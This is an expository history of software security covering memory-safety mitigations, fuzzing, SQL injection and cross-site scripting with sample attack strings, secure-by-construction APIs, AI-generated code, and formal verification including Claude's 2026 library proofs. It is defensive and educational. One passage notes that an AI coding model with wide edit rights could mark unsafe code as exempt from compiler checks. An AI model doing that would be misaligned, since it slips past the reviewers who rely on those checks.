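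In *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization*, a mailing-list reply, a critic who signed himself Brad objected that the test server unrealistically favoured the attacker by accepting 150 connections at once. But even if a server accepted only one connection at a time and the attack took 150 times as long, it would still succeed in nine hours on average.

The PaX developers suggested pairing ASLR with a monitor that reacts to crashes. Shacham and colleagues pointed out that a monitor that shuts down the server lets attackers easily take a company offline. If the monitor waits for ten crashes in a minute before acting, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and find a 16-bit value in about two and a half days on average.

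Adding more random bits to ASLR does not help against an attacker who can read an address. ASLR as PaX built it moves each region of memory as a whole, so one leaked address reveals where everything else in that region is. Szekeres and colleagues listed six exploits that got past both ASLR and non-executable memory, using flaws from 2011 and 2012 in products including Firefox, Internet Explorer and Adobe Flash. All six combined an information leak with return-oriented programming. In three, the attacker overwrote the stored length of a text string, then used a script to read past the string's real end. Browsers run scripts from the sites their users visit, so an attacker could collect the leaked addresses and build the rest of the exploit on the victim's machine.

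### Control-flow integrity

Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed control-flow integrity in 2005. An analysis of the program determines in advance where each function may return to and which functions each indirect call (one that takes its destination from memory) may reach. The program then checks the destination before every return and indirect call. Most of Shacham's fragments begin where no legitimate return or call would land, so a chain of them should fail at the first check.

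The shorter the list of permitted destinations, the stronger the protection. If fifty parts of a program call the same function, the function is allowed to return to any of them, although only one is correct at a given moment. A shadow stack solves this by keeping a second copy of each return address for comparison. Abadi's system slowed programs by 16 percent on average and 45 percent at worst, and adding a shadow stack raised the average to 21 percent.

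Libraries were another difficulty, because an exact list requires analysing the whole program and most programs load libraries that other people have compiled separately. The original implementation therefore allowed an indirect call to reach any function whose address the program used anywhere. This made libraries easier to replace but gave attackers more functions to jump to. Microsoft introduced a similarly permissive scheme, Control Flow Guard, in Windows in late 2014. That year, researchers published attacks that jumped only to destinations such schemes permit. Even an exact list would not protect the "isAdmin" value, because an attacker can change it without an illegitimate jump.

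### Why the stronger protections went unused

Szekeres and colleagues compared how much each protection slowed programs with whether anyone had deployed it. The slowdown figures are only rough estimates because they came from each tool's developers, who used different machines and test programs.

| Protection | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In general use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
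| Non-executable data | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| ASLR, libraries only | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| ASLR, whole program, 32-bit Linux | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | 16% | 45% | No |
| Full memory safety for C | 116% | 300% | No |

Only the last of these would have stopped every memory-corruption attack, and it more than doubled the running time. Szekeres and colleagues estimated that protections rarely gained wide use if they slowed programs by more than about 10 percent, and noted that some people in the industry put the limit at 5 percent. Most Linux distributions left the main program at a fixed address because varying the address slowed it by 10 percent, even though a fixed address gave attackers code at known locations.

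Some defences went unused for reasons other than speed. Write Integrity Testing slowed programs by about 10 percent and blocked many more attacks than canaries did, yet nobody deployed it. Szekeres and colleagues blamed compatibility. The tool for full memory safety, for example, keeps a separate record of each pointer's bounds. If an older, unprotected library changes a pointer, the record goes out of date, and the tool may halt a correct program. Software companies would not accept such false alarms, and they could not recompile every library their customers used. They also rejected tools that required programmers to annotate or rewrite source code.

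The survey focused on software changes, treating new hardware features as unrealistic. Processor makers later built some of these checks into their chips, including shadow stacks and memory tagging. Combining software protections remained difficult. In 2026, Laramore and colleagues found that C programs with layered protections took 1.5 to 4.5 times as long to run as Rust equivalents in most tests. They also found that one pair of protections crashed immediately when used together.

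### Fuzzing, sanitizers and Heartbleed

Other researchers worked on finding the flaws before release. In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was using Unix over a telephone line during a storm and noticed that stray characters from line noise were crashing ordinary programs. His students then fed random characters to dozens of standard Unix tools, a method Miller named fuzzing. On each version of Unix they tried, between a quarter and a third of the tools crashed or hung.

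Purely random input seldom gets beyond a program's first checks. American Fuzzy Lop, a free fuzzer released in 2013, records which parts of the program each input reaches. It keeps any input that reaches new code and changes it further, so its inputs gradually get deeper into the program.

Fuzzers also need a way to detect errors, because many memory errors do not cause a crash. Sanitizers add checks to a program during testing. AddressSanitizer, which Google engineers presented in 2012, keeps a map of the memory the program may use and stops the program when it touches anything else. It slowed programs by 73 percent on average, while the older tool Valgrind made them about ten times slower. Such slowdowns were acceptable in testing but far too great for software in daily use. Both tools could still miss a use-after-free once the allocator had reused the freed block, as in the chat server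 example.

The best-known flaw that this kind of testing missed is Heartbleed, in the cryptographic library OpenSSL. OpenSSL's developers released the faulty code in March 2012, and it remained in use until April 2014. With each message, an attacker could make a server return up to 64 kilobytes of its memory.

The over-read usually caused no crash, so a fuzzer without a sanitizer had nothing to detect. A fuzzer also had to get far enough into an encrypted connection to reach the faulty code, and then send a message with the wrong length. OpenSSL kept some freed memory for its own reuse, which could hide errors from testing tools. Neel Mehta at Google found the flaw independently of engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon, who found it while improving their own testing product.

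A year later the journalist Hanno Böck ran American Fuzzy Lop with AddressSanitizer on the old version of OpenSSL and found Heartbleed in about six hours. He knew which part of the library to test, so someone without that knowledge might have taken longer.

Canaries, non-executable memory and control-flow integrity did not protect against Heartbleed, because the attacker overwrote nothing and the server ran only its own instructions. ASLR did not help either, since the attacker did not need to know any address.

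### Failed defences or costlier attacks

The mitigations did not make memory errors harmless. Szekeres and colleagues concluded that attackers could defeat every protection then in general use. Contestants at hacking competitions exploited Chrome, one of the most secure browsers, four times in 2012. Shacham and colleagues had written in 2004 that the only benefit of PaX-style randomisation on 32-bit machines was to slow worms slightly.

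Exploits had nevertheless become much harder to write. In 1996 an attacker could often succeed with one overflow and one known address. The exploits in the 2013 survey also needed an information leak and a chain of code fragments that matched the victim's software, and most needed a script running on the victim's machine. Slammer could not have spread this way, because it sent a single packet and never read a reply. If the address had been randomised with 16 bits, a packet with a fixed address would have worked about once in 65,536 attempts, and the failures would usually have crashed the database.

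The later history of worms gives this view some support. Outbreaks like those of 2003 became less common after 2004, although Conficker infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008. Mitigations probably explain only part of this decline, because the Windows XP update that introduced non-executable memory also switched on a firewall, which blocked many of the unsolicited connections that worms relied on.

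The evidence suggests that these defences made attacks harder rather than failing outright, at least for attacks on large numbers of machines at once. The extra work mattered less to a government or criminal group that could pay specialists and use one exploit against many victims. Some of that work was also temporary. By 2011 researchers had software that built return-oriented exploits automatically, so attackers no longer had to assemble the chains by hand, as Shacham had in 2007.

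## 1998–2026: SQL injection and cross-site scripting outlast their known fixes

In the late 1990s companies began connecting their databases to websites, and injection flaws became common. In an injection flaw, a program puts an outsider's data into text that another program will interpret as commands. The sendmail hole that the Morris worm used was an early flaw of a similar kind. On the web, the two best-known kinds are SQL injection, where the commands go to a database, and cross-site scripting (XSS), where they go to a visitor's browser. Canaries and randomised addresses don't help against either, because the attacker doesn't corrupt any memory.

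### A login query

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose a site checks each login by pasting the visitor's name and password into a ready-made query. (Real sites should store passwords in scrambled form, but the flaw works the same way.)

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'rosebud'
```

If the database finds an account with that name and password, the site lets the visitor in. The quotation marks show the database where each piece of data begins and ends, but a visitor can type quotation marks too. If someone enters `alice' --` as the name and `x` as the password, the site builds a different query:

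```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' -- ' AND password = 'x'
```

The visitor's quotation mark ends the name early. Two hyphens begin a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check, and returns Alice's account. As with the 24-byte name, the input runs past the place meant for data into the part that controls what happens next. Other inputs can make the database return or change other customers' records.

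A parameterised query keeps the command and the data apart. The program first sends the command with placeholders:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The database analyses this text and settles what the query will do, which is to compare each of two columns with a value. The program then sends the two values separately, and the database never analyses them as SQL, so quotation marks and hyphens in them have no special meaning. If someone enters `alice' --`, the database looks for a user with that nine-character name and finds nobody.

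A placeholder can stand for a value but usually not for the name of a table or column. If a site lets visitors choose how to sort results, for instance, the programmer has to build that part of the query some other way, preferably by picking from a fixed list of column names. Programmers can also leave a query vulnerable by using placeholders for some inputs but pasting others into the command. In a book on secure systems, Google engineers give the full condition for preventing injection: developers must control all the code in a query, and outside input must enter only through placeholders.

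### A page that repeats what visitors type

A web page also mixes data with commands. *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers*, a guide from CERT/CC, the emergency response team set up after the Morris worm, explains that a page contains text and markup, which the browser interprets. Markup is the part in angle brackets, and a `<script>` tag begins a program.

Suppose a site shows each visitor's comment between two paragraph tags. If someone posts a script as a comment, every later visitor's browser runs it. The script came from the site, so the browser lets it do what the site's own scripts can do, such as reading the visitor's private messages or sending requests in the visitor's name.

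The site can prevent this by escaping the comment, which means replacing special characters with codes. The browser displays the code `&lt;` as a left angle bracket without starting a tag. But which characters are dangerous depends on where in the page the text appears.

| Where the text lands | Template | What an attacker could use | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between tags | `<p>TEXT</p>` | A left angle bracket | Write it as `&lt;` |
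| In a quoted attribute | `<input value="TEXT">` | A quotation mark | Write it as `&quot;` |
| In a link's address | `<a href="TEXT">` | An address beginning with `javascript:` | Also accept only ordinary web addresses |
| In a script | `var name = "TEXT";` | A quotation mark or a closing script tag | Use JavaScript's own escape codes |

HTML escaping doesn't block a link address that starts with `javascript:`, because that prefix contains none of the characters that escaping changes. A developer can escape the address correctly and still give visitors a link that runs an attacker's program.

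Some places in a web page need two kinds of escaping in the right order. For example, a button's HTML attribute may contain a short script that includes the visitor's name. The browser first decodes the HTML codes in the attribute and then runs the result as a script. If the site escaped a quotation mark in the name for HTML only, the browser turns it back into a quotation mark before running the script, where it can end the name early. In *Securing the Tangled Web*, Kern (2014) called script injection "deceptively simple in cause and remedy" but surprisingly difficult to prevent in large applications.

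Attempts to recognise and remove dangerous input have often failed. In October 2005 Samy Kamkar put a script in his profile on the social network MySpace that copied itself into the profile of anyone who viewed it. MySpace removed the word "javascript" from profiles, but Kamkar split the word over two lines, and some browsers still ran the script. It reached more than a million profiles within a day.

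### Published by February 2000

rain.forest.puppy (1998), in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, gave the account of SQL injection that security writers usually cite as the first. *Phrack* published it on December 25, 1998, two years after Aleph One's lesson on buffer overflows. The author, whose real name is Jeff Forristal, described how a visitor could add commands to a query on Microsoft's database, and wrote that Microsoft did not consider this a problem.

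In early 2000 Forristal changed the name of a discussion board in a forum's web address. The forum returned an error message containing the whole database query, which used his text as a table name. A table name is one of the parts of a query where a placeholder would not have worked.

On February 2, 2000, CERT/CC and four US government bodies published *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests*, the first official warning about cross-site scripting. Marc Slemko, a programmer who announced the warning on a mailing list, noted that the name "cross site scripting" was not entirely accurate. It fits attacks in which one site sends a script through another, for example in the address of a link, but an attacker can also store the script on the target site, as Kamkar did.

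Parameterised queries were older than both publications. Microsoft's ODBC, a standard way for programs to connect to databases, offered them in the early 1990s, and Java's equivalent had them in 1997. Programmers valued them partly for speed, since the database could analyse a query once and run it many times with different values. MySQL, the free database behind many small websites, added them only in 2004, so many amateur developers got the fix several years after the flaw became public.

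### First and second in the latest ranking

In the 2025 edition of the Top 25, MITRE ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. As MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains, the ranking draws on 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025. Each kind of weakness gets a score for how common it is and how severe its vulnerabilities are on average:

score = 100 × (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min) × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

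Here n is the number of records with that weakness and s is their average severity. The minimum and maximum values come from the whole dataset. If two weaknesses are equally severe but one is half as common, the less common one gets roughly half the score.

The formula does not count attacks. Only 7 of the cross-site scripting vulnerabilities and 4 of the SQL injection vulnerabilities were in the catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, compared with 20 for operating-system command injection, which ranks ninth. The high ranks of cross-site scripting and SQL injection mainly show that developers keep making these mistakes and people keep reporting them.

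MITRE's rankings are difficult to compare over time because its method has changed since 2019. In that year's ranking, which Security Magazine reprinted, cross-site scripting was second and SQL injection sixth. In 2025, MITRE stopped counting specific weaknesses, such as stack-based overflows, under broader ones. Out-of-bounds writes fell from second to fifth that year, so SQL injection's move from third to second may be partly due to this change.

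Cross-site scripting records also rose by more than 3,000 in a year, and SQL injection records by almost 1,000. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) attributes the increases partly to growth in the whole catalogue and to missing classifications the year before. The increases give no sign that either class was disappearing, though they don't prove that developers were making more mistakes.

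### MOVEit

A single SQL injection flaw can still do great damage. Many organisations use Progress Software's MOVEit Transfer to exchange large or confidential files. In late May 2023, the criminal group Cl0p began exploiting a zero-day in its web interface that let attackers send commands to the product's database without logging in. Cl0p used the flaw to install a program on the servers and download the files.

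According to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024), Progress released patches for three critical vulnerabilities in MOVEit between May 31 and June 15. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people. Most of those people had probably never heard of MOVEit, but their data was in files that an employer, a pension fund or one of its contractors had sent through it.

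The attacks prompted two US agencies, CISA and the FBI, to issue a warning in March 2024, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*. They wrote that the industry had known for decades how to eliminate these defects at scale. They recommended parameterised queries and said that filtering dangerous input is brittle and can often be bypassed. In September they issued *Malicious Cyber Actors Use Cross-Site Scripting Vulnerability to Compromise Systems*, in which they called cross-site scripting preventable and said it should not be present in software products.

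New SQL injection flaws continued to appear. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* includes one from 2025 in Fortinet's FortiWeb, a firewall that companies buy partly to block SQL injection.

### Why developers keep making the mistake

Programmers learn early on to join pieces of text, and a query built this way usually works. The developer may first notice a problem when a customer named O'Brien can't log in because the apostrophe ends the name early. The developer may then be tempted to fix how that one page handles apostrophes and leave every other query unchanged.

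Developers of programming languages often keep unsafe functions so that old programs will still run, as the C committee did with gets(). The web language PHP had MySQL functions that offered no placeholders. Its developers added a replacement with placeholders in 2004 but didn't remove the old functions until December 2015. For eleven years, beginners could use either set, and many existing tutorials taught the old one.

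Some programmers copy vulnerable code from tutorials. In 2017 Tommi Unruh and colleagues took vulnerable examples from popular PHP tutorials and searched 64,415 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for similar code. They found 117 vulnerabilities that closely resembled the tutorial code. Because they used only a handful of tutorials and looked for near copies, their results don't show how much of the problem copying causes.

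Even well-trained developers have to get every case right. Kern (2024) points out in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* that a large web application can have hundreds of places where a single mistake compromises the whole application. Suppose there are 500 and a developer handles each correctly 99.5 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 500 right is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8 percent. With 99.9 percent accuracy, the chance is still only about 61 percent.

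Developers often can't tell how to handle data correctly, either. When a programmer retrieves a stored comment to display it, an earlier part of the system may already have escaped it. Escaping it twice shows readers stray codes, while not escaping it at all may let a script run. To find out whether it has been escaped, the programmer would have to trace the comment through code that other teams wrote.

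In the 2024 alert, CISA and the FBI blamed SQL injection on developers' inattention to good practice. Kern, who works on security at Google, thinks that explanation misses the cause, because even people who thoroughly understand the flaw occasionally introduce it. Their advice is similar, since the agencies also wanted manufacturers to provide libraries that use the safe method by default. But if Kern is right, more training alone will not make the flaws rare.

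*CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5 percent of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to kinds of weakness that have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA's later explanation puts more weight on management, attributing the survival of these weaknesses to organisational culture rather than technical difficulty. This raises the question of what vendors gain or lose by fixing them.

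Some widely used tools have adopted safer defaults. The web framework Django began escaping text automatically in 2008, and Ruby on Rails did so in 2010. Both apply the escaping rule for text between HTML tags, which does not make a `javascript:` link safe. Many sites also run add-ons by small developers who may bypass the framework. The security company Patchstack counted 7,966 new vulnerabilities in the WordPress publishing system and its add-ons in 2024. Nearly half were cross-site scripting, and only seven of the total were in WordPress itself.

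### Making the unsafe query fail to compile

Google's engineers concluded that developers should not have the unsafe option. Most database libraries accept a query as a string, the general type for any text, so the compiler can't distinguish a programmer's command from user input. Google's internal library for its Spanner database instead accepts queries only as a type called TrustedSqlString.

A developer can create a TrustedSqlString from text written directly in the program, or from another trusted source such as a configuration file, and can join several together. The library provides no way to add an ordinary string. If a developer tries to paste a visitor's name into a query, the program does not compile. The developer has to pass the name as a parameter, which keeps the query safe even if the developer has never heard of SQL injection.

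Google treats web pages similarly. Functions that insert markup into a page require a type called SafeHtml, which developers obtain from templates that escape each piece of text according to where it will appear. Developers therefore no longer have to make the decisions in the table above. In an earlier doctoral thesis on injection flaws, Martin Johns proposed a dedicated type for assembling code and proved that it keeps data and code separate.

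According to Kern, Google used to find tens of cross-site scripting vulnerabilities a year in each large application such as Gmail. By 2024 the number across all applications built on the new frameworks was in the low single digits. Nobody had ever reported a cross-site scripting vulnerability in the web version of Google Photos, and SQL injection had almost vanished from the company's internal code. A small team of security engineers maintained the libraries for many thousands of developers.

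These are Google's own figures. Fewer reports could mean that fewer people were looking, but Google pays outsiders who report such flaws, so researchers had a reason to keep searching. The compiler also rejects the mistake wherever a developer makes it, which explains why reports fell.

Some older components still use plain strings, and they account for part of the remaining risk. Google told the US standards agency NIST that developers can also exempt a labelled block of code from the checks, but an expert must review it. Such blocks are rare. *Safe Coding* (2025), a later account from Google's security engineers, compares this arrangement to a mathematical proof in parts. Experts check the few modules that perform risky operations, and the compiler checks that the rest of the program performs those operations only through them.

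Most companies would find this harder than Google did. Google's developers share libraries and build tools, so a small group can change an interface and require everyone to use it. A typical company combines outside frameworks and old code that expects plain strings. Many sites also use languages such as PHP, Python or JavaScript, which don't normally check types before a program runs.

Trusted Types, a web standard proposed by Google's engineers, moves part of the check into the browser. A site sends its pages with an instruction telling the browser to refuse plain strings in functions that could turn text into a running script. The site's scripts must first pass the text through one of a few approved routines, which reviewers can examine closely. Google's Chrome has supported Trusted Types since 2020, Apple's Safari added it in 2025, and Mozilla's Firefox followed in 2026.

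The browser enforces Trusted Types only on sites that enable the feature, and only for text that scripts insert after the page has loaded. If the server has already put an attacker's script into the page, the browser can't distinguish it from the site's own scripts, so the server still needs safe templates.

### Code written by AI

Language models learn to program largely from public code, which contains both safe and unsafe ways of writing a query. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub's Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, tasks where well-known mistakes were likely. About 40 percent of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable.

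In a larger test in 2025, the security company Veracode asked more than 100 language models to complete 80 functions, each of which could be finished safely or unsafely. The instructions did not mention security. The models avoided SQL injection in about 80 percent of the relevant cases but cross-site scripting in only about 14 percent. In an update that October, OpenAI's GPT-5 with extended reasoning produced secure code in about 70 percent of all tasks, compared with 55 percent for the models in the first test.

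Veracode sells tools that find such flaws, and it used its own scanner to judge the results. The gap between the two flaws is still plausible, because a single line of code shows whether a query uses placeholders. Preventing cross-site scripting may depend on where a piece of text came from and whether other code has already escaped it, and the unfinished function given to a model may not include that information. Kern described the same difficulty for human programmers.

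In *BaxBench* (2025), Mark Vero and colleagues attacked complete server programs written by language models. On average, they could exploit about half of the programs that otherwise worked correctly. All these tests used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the failure rates may no longer hold.

Google's type checks apply no matter who wrote the code. If an AI model pastes untrusted text into a query, the compiler returns an error, and the model can correct the query. A model with permission to edit the whole project could instead mark the code as exempt, so the protection still depends on someone reviewing the exemptions.

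## 2009–2026: software proved correct, and what the proofs cost

Testing can show that a program has flaws but cannot show that it has none, as Karger and Schell warned after breaking into Multics. A mathematical proof can in principle rule out a whole class of vulnerability. In 1949 Alan Turing sketched how to check a program by reasoning about it, and Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed systematic methods for doing so in the late 1960s.

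During the 1970s two groups in California tried to apply such methods to operating systems. The research institute SRI designed a "Provably Secure Operating System" but carried out few of the proofs, and researchers at UCLA verified only part of a secure core for Unix. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that the effort to prove programs correct would fail. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a proof because colleagues read it, discuss it and use it, and that nobody would do that with a long, tedious proof about one program.

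The Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a security kernel for its VAX computers, with Karger among the designers. The company wanted the highest grade in the Pentagon's security criteria. That grade required a mathematical specification of the design and a proof that the design obeyed the security rules, but no proof about the code. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, shortly before its release, mainly because too few customers wanted it and export rules limited sales abroad. Steve Lipner, who managed the work, later helped create Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, which relies on reviews and testing instead of proofs. Gavran (2026) writes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that engineers long considered verification useful only in very niche cases, if at all.

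### A proof about a 16-byte buffer

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets a written specification. The program from the first section that reads a user's name into a 16-byte buffer is small enough to serve as an example. A safe version, with the positions in the buffer numbered from 0 to 15, could look like this:

```
i = 0
while i < 16 and i < length(name):
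    buffer[i] = name[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The specification is a precise statement of what the program must do. Here it could be "For every name, the program writes only to positions 0 to 15." The implementation is the code above, and the proof is an argument that the code meets the specification. The value of `i` starts at 0 and only increases, so it is never negative. The program writes only after checking that `i` is less than 16, and nothing changes `i` between that check and the write. Every write therefore falls between positions 0 and 15. The proof covers names of every length, whereas a tester could try only particular lengths, such as 5, 16 and 24 bytes.

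The last part is the proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Widely used systems with such checkers include Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). With a checker, nobody has to read the tedious details, which resolves part of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's objection. Kleppmann (2025) adds in *Prediction* that the checker makes language models suitable for writing proofs. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

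This specification is weak. A program that copied nothing would satisfy it, because it would never write outside the buffer. A stronger specification would also require the buffer to end up holding the whole name, or its first 16 bytes if the name is longer. A proof of functional correctness shows that code does everything its specification requires.

### seL4

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA completed such a proof for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the core of an operating system reduced to a few essential jobs, such as controlling which programs may use which memory.

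Klein's team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do in response to each request, and a second, more detailed description of how it should do it. They proved that the C code did only what the detailed description allowed, and that the detailed description allowed only what the abstract specification did. Buffer overflows and uses of freed memory would violate the specification, so the proof rules them out for every input.

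Verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. Almost half of the proof effort went into reusable tools and libraries, and Klein's team estimated it could verify a second, similar kernel in about six person-years.

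The verifiers also found 144 defects in the kernel's code, in addition to the 16 that people using it had found before verification began in earnest.

Klein's team had to assume that the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the processor were correct. Later attacks on hardware undermined the assumption about the processor. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein extended the proof to the compiled machine code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. Programs running on seL4 can still contain any kind of flaw, but the kernel can stop an attacker who takes over one program from reaching the others.

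### CompCert and the search for compiler bugs

A compiler can introduce an error into a correct program when it translates the source code into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France built CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

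CompCert doesn't make C safe. C doesn't define what a program does after a buffer overflow, so the compiler has no defined behavior to preserve.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published an independent test of CompCert in 2011. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that each had only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, so any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including some in GCC and LLVM, the two main free compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced faulty machine code without any warning.

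In CompCert, Csmith found errors in an early stage that Leroy's team had not verified. It also found that the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, and CompCert sometimes generated larger ones. Csmith found no wrong translations in the verified stages after about six years of processor time. This is good evidence for verification, because the same tests found errors in the corresponding stages of every other compiler tested.

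### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which keep data consistent across several computers. They found them by reading code and testing. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results, but none was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

Eleven of the sixteen bugs were in the unverified code that connected the verified parts to the network and the disk. Oversized messages could crash a server, for example, and in one system badly encoded requests allowed command injection. Three more bugs were in specifications, one of which omitted the requirement that each request take effect exactly once. The last two were in the verification tools, and one of them let a tool report success after the underlying prover had crashed.

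A programmer writing at kirancodes.me ran a similar test on lean-zip, a verified compression library. One of its main theorems concerns any data shorter than a gigabyte, at any compression level:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The programmer had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, attack the library over a weekend with a fuzzer and several tools for detecting memory errors. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reprints the results. In 105 million runs, Claude found no buffer overflows or uses of freed memory in the library's own code. It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, and the other was in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

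Fonseca's team and Claude both searched parts that the proofs covered and parts that they didn't, and found bugs only in the parts that weren't covered. But a hole in the connecting code can be as useful to an attacker as one in the core. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that even seL4 and CompCert had bugs. Keles wants engineers to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and list everything the proof assumes.

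### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, people proved only small programs correct. Galois, a formal methods company, reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. In February 2026 Theorem, a start-up that builds AI for program verification, translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean with about two person-days of work. It estimated that people would have needed 2.75 person-years.

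In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem published proofs about widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library.

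A fuzz test is a short program that passes a block of bytes to a library. For example, a test for an XML library has the library parse the bytes as an XML document. Even if a fuzzer runs the test on millions of blocks without a failure, the developers know only that those particular inputs were harmless.

Anthropic and Theorem kept the tests but, instead of running them on a sample of inputs, used proofs to cover every input up to a fixed size. They compiled each test together with its library into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. An assertion is a condition that the programmer has written into the code and expects always to hold.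 The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

The theorem also needs a mathematical description of the computer, including what each RISC-V instruction does to memory and how Linux responds to the program's requests. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq that the program, running on the computer as described, could never reach a failure. Rocq's kernel, the small part that checks proofs, accepted or rejected each one.

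Working from the machine code meant nobody had to trust the compiler or rewrite a library in a language designed for verification. It also made the proofs very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Keles gives a total of a billion lines for the project, which may include proofs that Claude wrote and later discarded.

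### Bugs the fuzzers had missed

If a library has a bug that the test can reach, the theorem is false and so cannot be proved. According to OpenNET, Claude found and repaired hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and buffer overflows, one of them in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. Fuzzers mostly try short inputs because those run faster, so they can miss an error for years if it appears only after many megabytes of input.

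Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies to the repaired version, so users benefit only once the library's maintainers adopt and release the repair. Anthropic published proofs for the programs that needed no changes and the specifications of programs that Claude could not prove correct, and invited others to check the work.

Claude also proved two stronger results. The first was that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. For the second, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard version of Python, behaves. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95 percent of cases, and the roughly 850 mismatches involved known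 edge cases.

### Limits of the library proofs

The proofs describe a simplified computer that runs one program with a fixed amount of memory and a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. They therefore don't cover errors that arise when two threads use the same memory, a common source of use-after-free flaws, or faults in real hardware. A library may also contain functions that none of the 239 tests reach.

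Most people also run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load them, along with the standard C library glibc, separately from the main program. The proofs cover RISC-V programs built as a single file with musl, a simpler C library. A flaw in a library's logic usually appears on every processor, so removing it helps x86 users too, but the proofs do not cover the files on their machines.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a first step towards closing this gap. In September 2026, two companies, Zellic and V12, began building a mathematical description of x86 programs that use glibc. Such programs are much harder to reason about. For example, musl's compiled RISC-V routine for comparing two strings has 14 instructions, while the version that glibc chose for the test machine has 316, including 45 jumps. By the end of October,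 the companies had a proof covering a complete run of one program. The proof assumes one processor model and does not rule out glibc crashing while starting up.

### Hours of work per line

| Project | Main property proved | Length of proof | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | The kernel does what its specification requires | 23 lines per line of C | About 20 person-years |
| CompCert | Compiled code keeps the meaning of the source | 8 lines per line of compiler | Several person-years |
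| OSS-Fuzz libraries (2026) | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | About 33 lines per machine instruction | A few weeks for a team |

At 1,800 working hours a year, the seL4 proof took about four hours per line of C. The effort for the libraries is harder to calculate, so this estimate is deliberately high. If all fifteen people who signed Anthropic's article worked full time for six weeks, they spent 3,600 hours. If 18,000 instructions is typical, the 239 programs contain about 4.3 million instructions, and each instruction took an average of three seconds of human work. A line of C might become five instructions, which would bring the effort to 15 seconds per line.

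Much of this code is repeated, because every program includes parts of the same C library and many libraries have several tests. If only a tenth of the code is distinct, the figure rises to two and a half minutes per line, about a hundredth of the figure for seL4. The estimate leaves out the cost of running Claude and the time spent building earlier tools. The result for each library is also much weaker than the one for seL4, so only part of the difference is a gain in efficiency.

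### Errors in the specification

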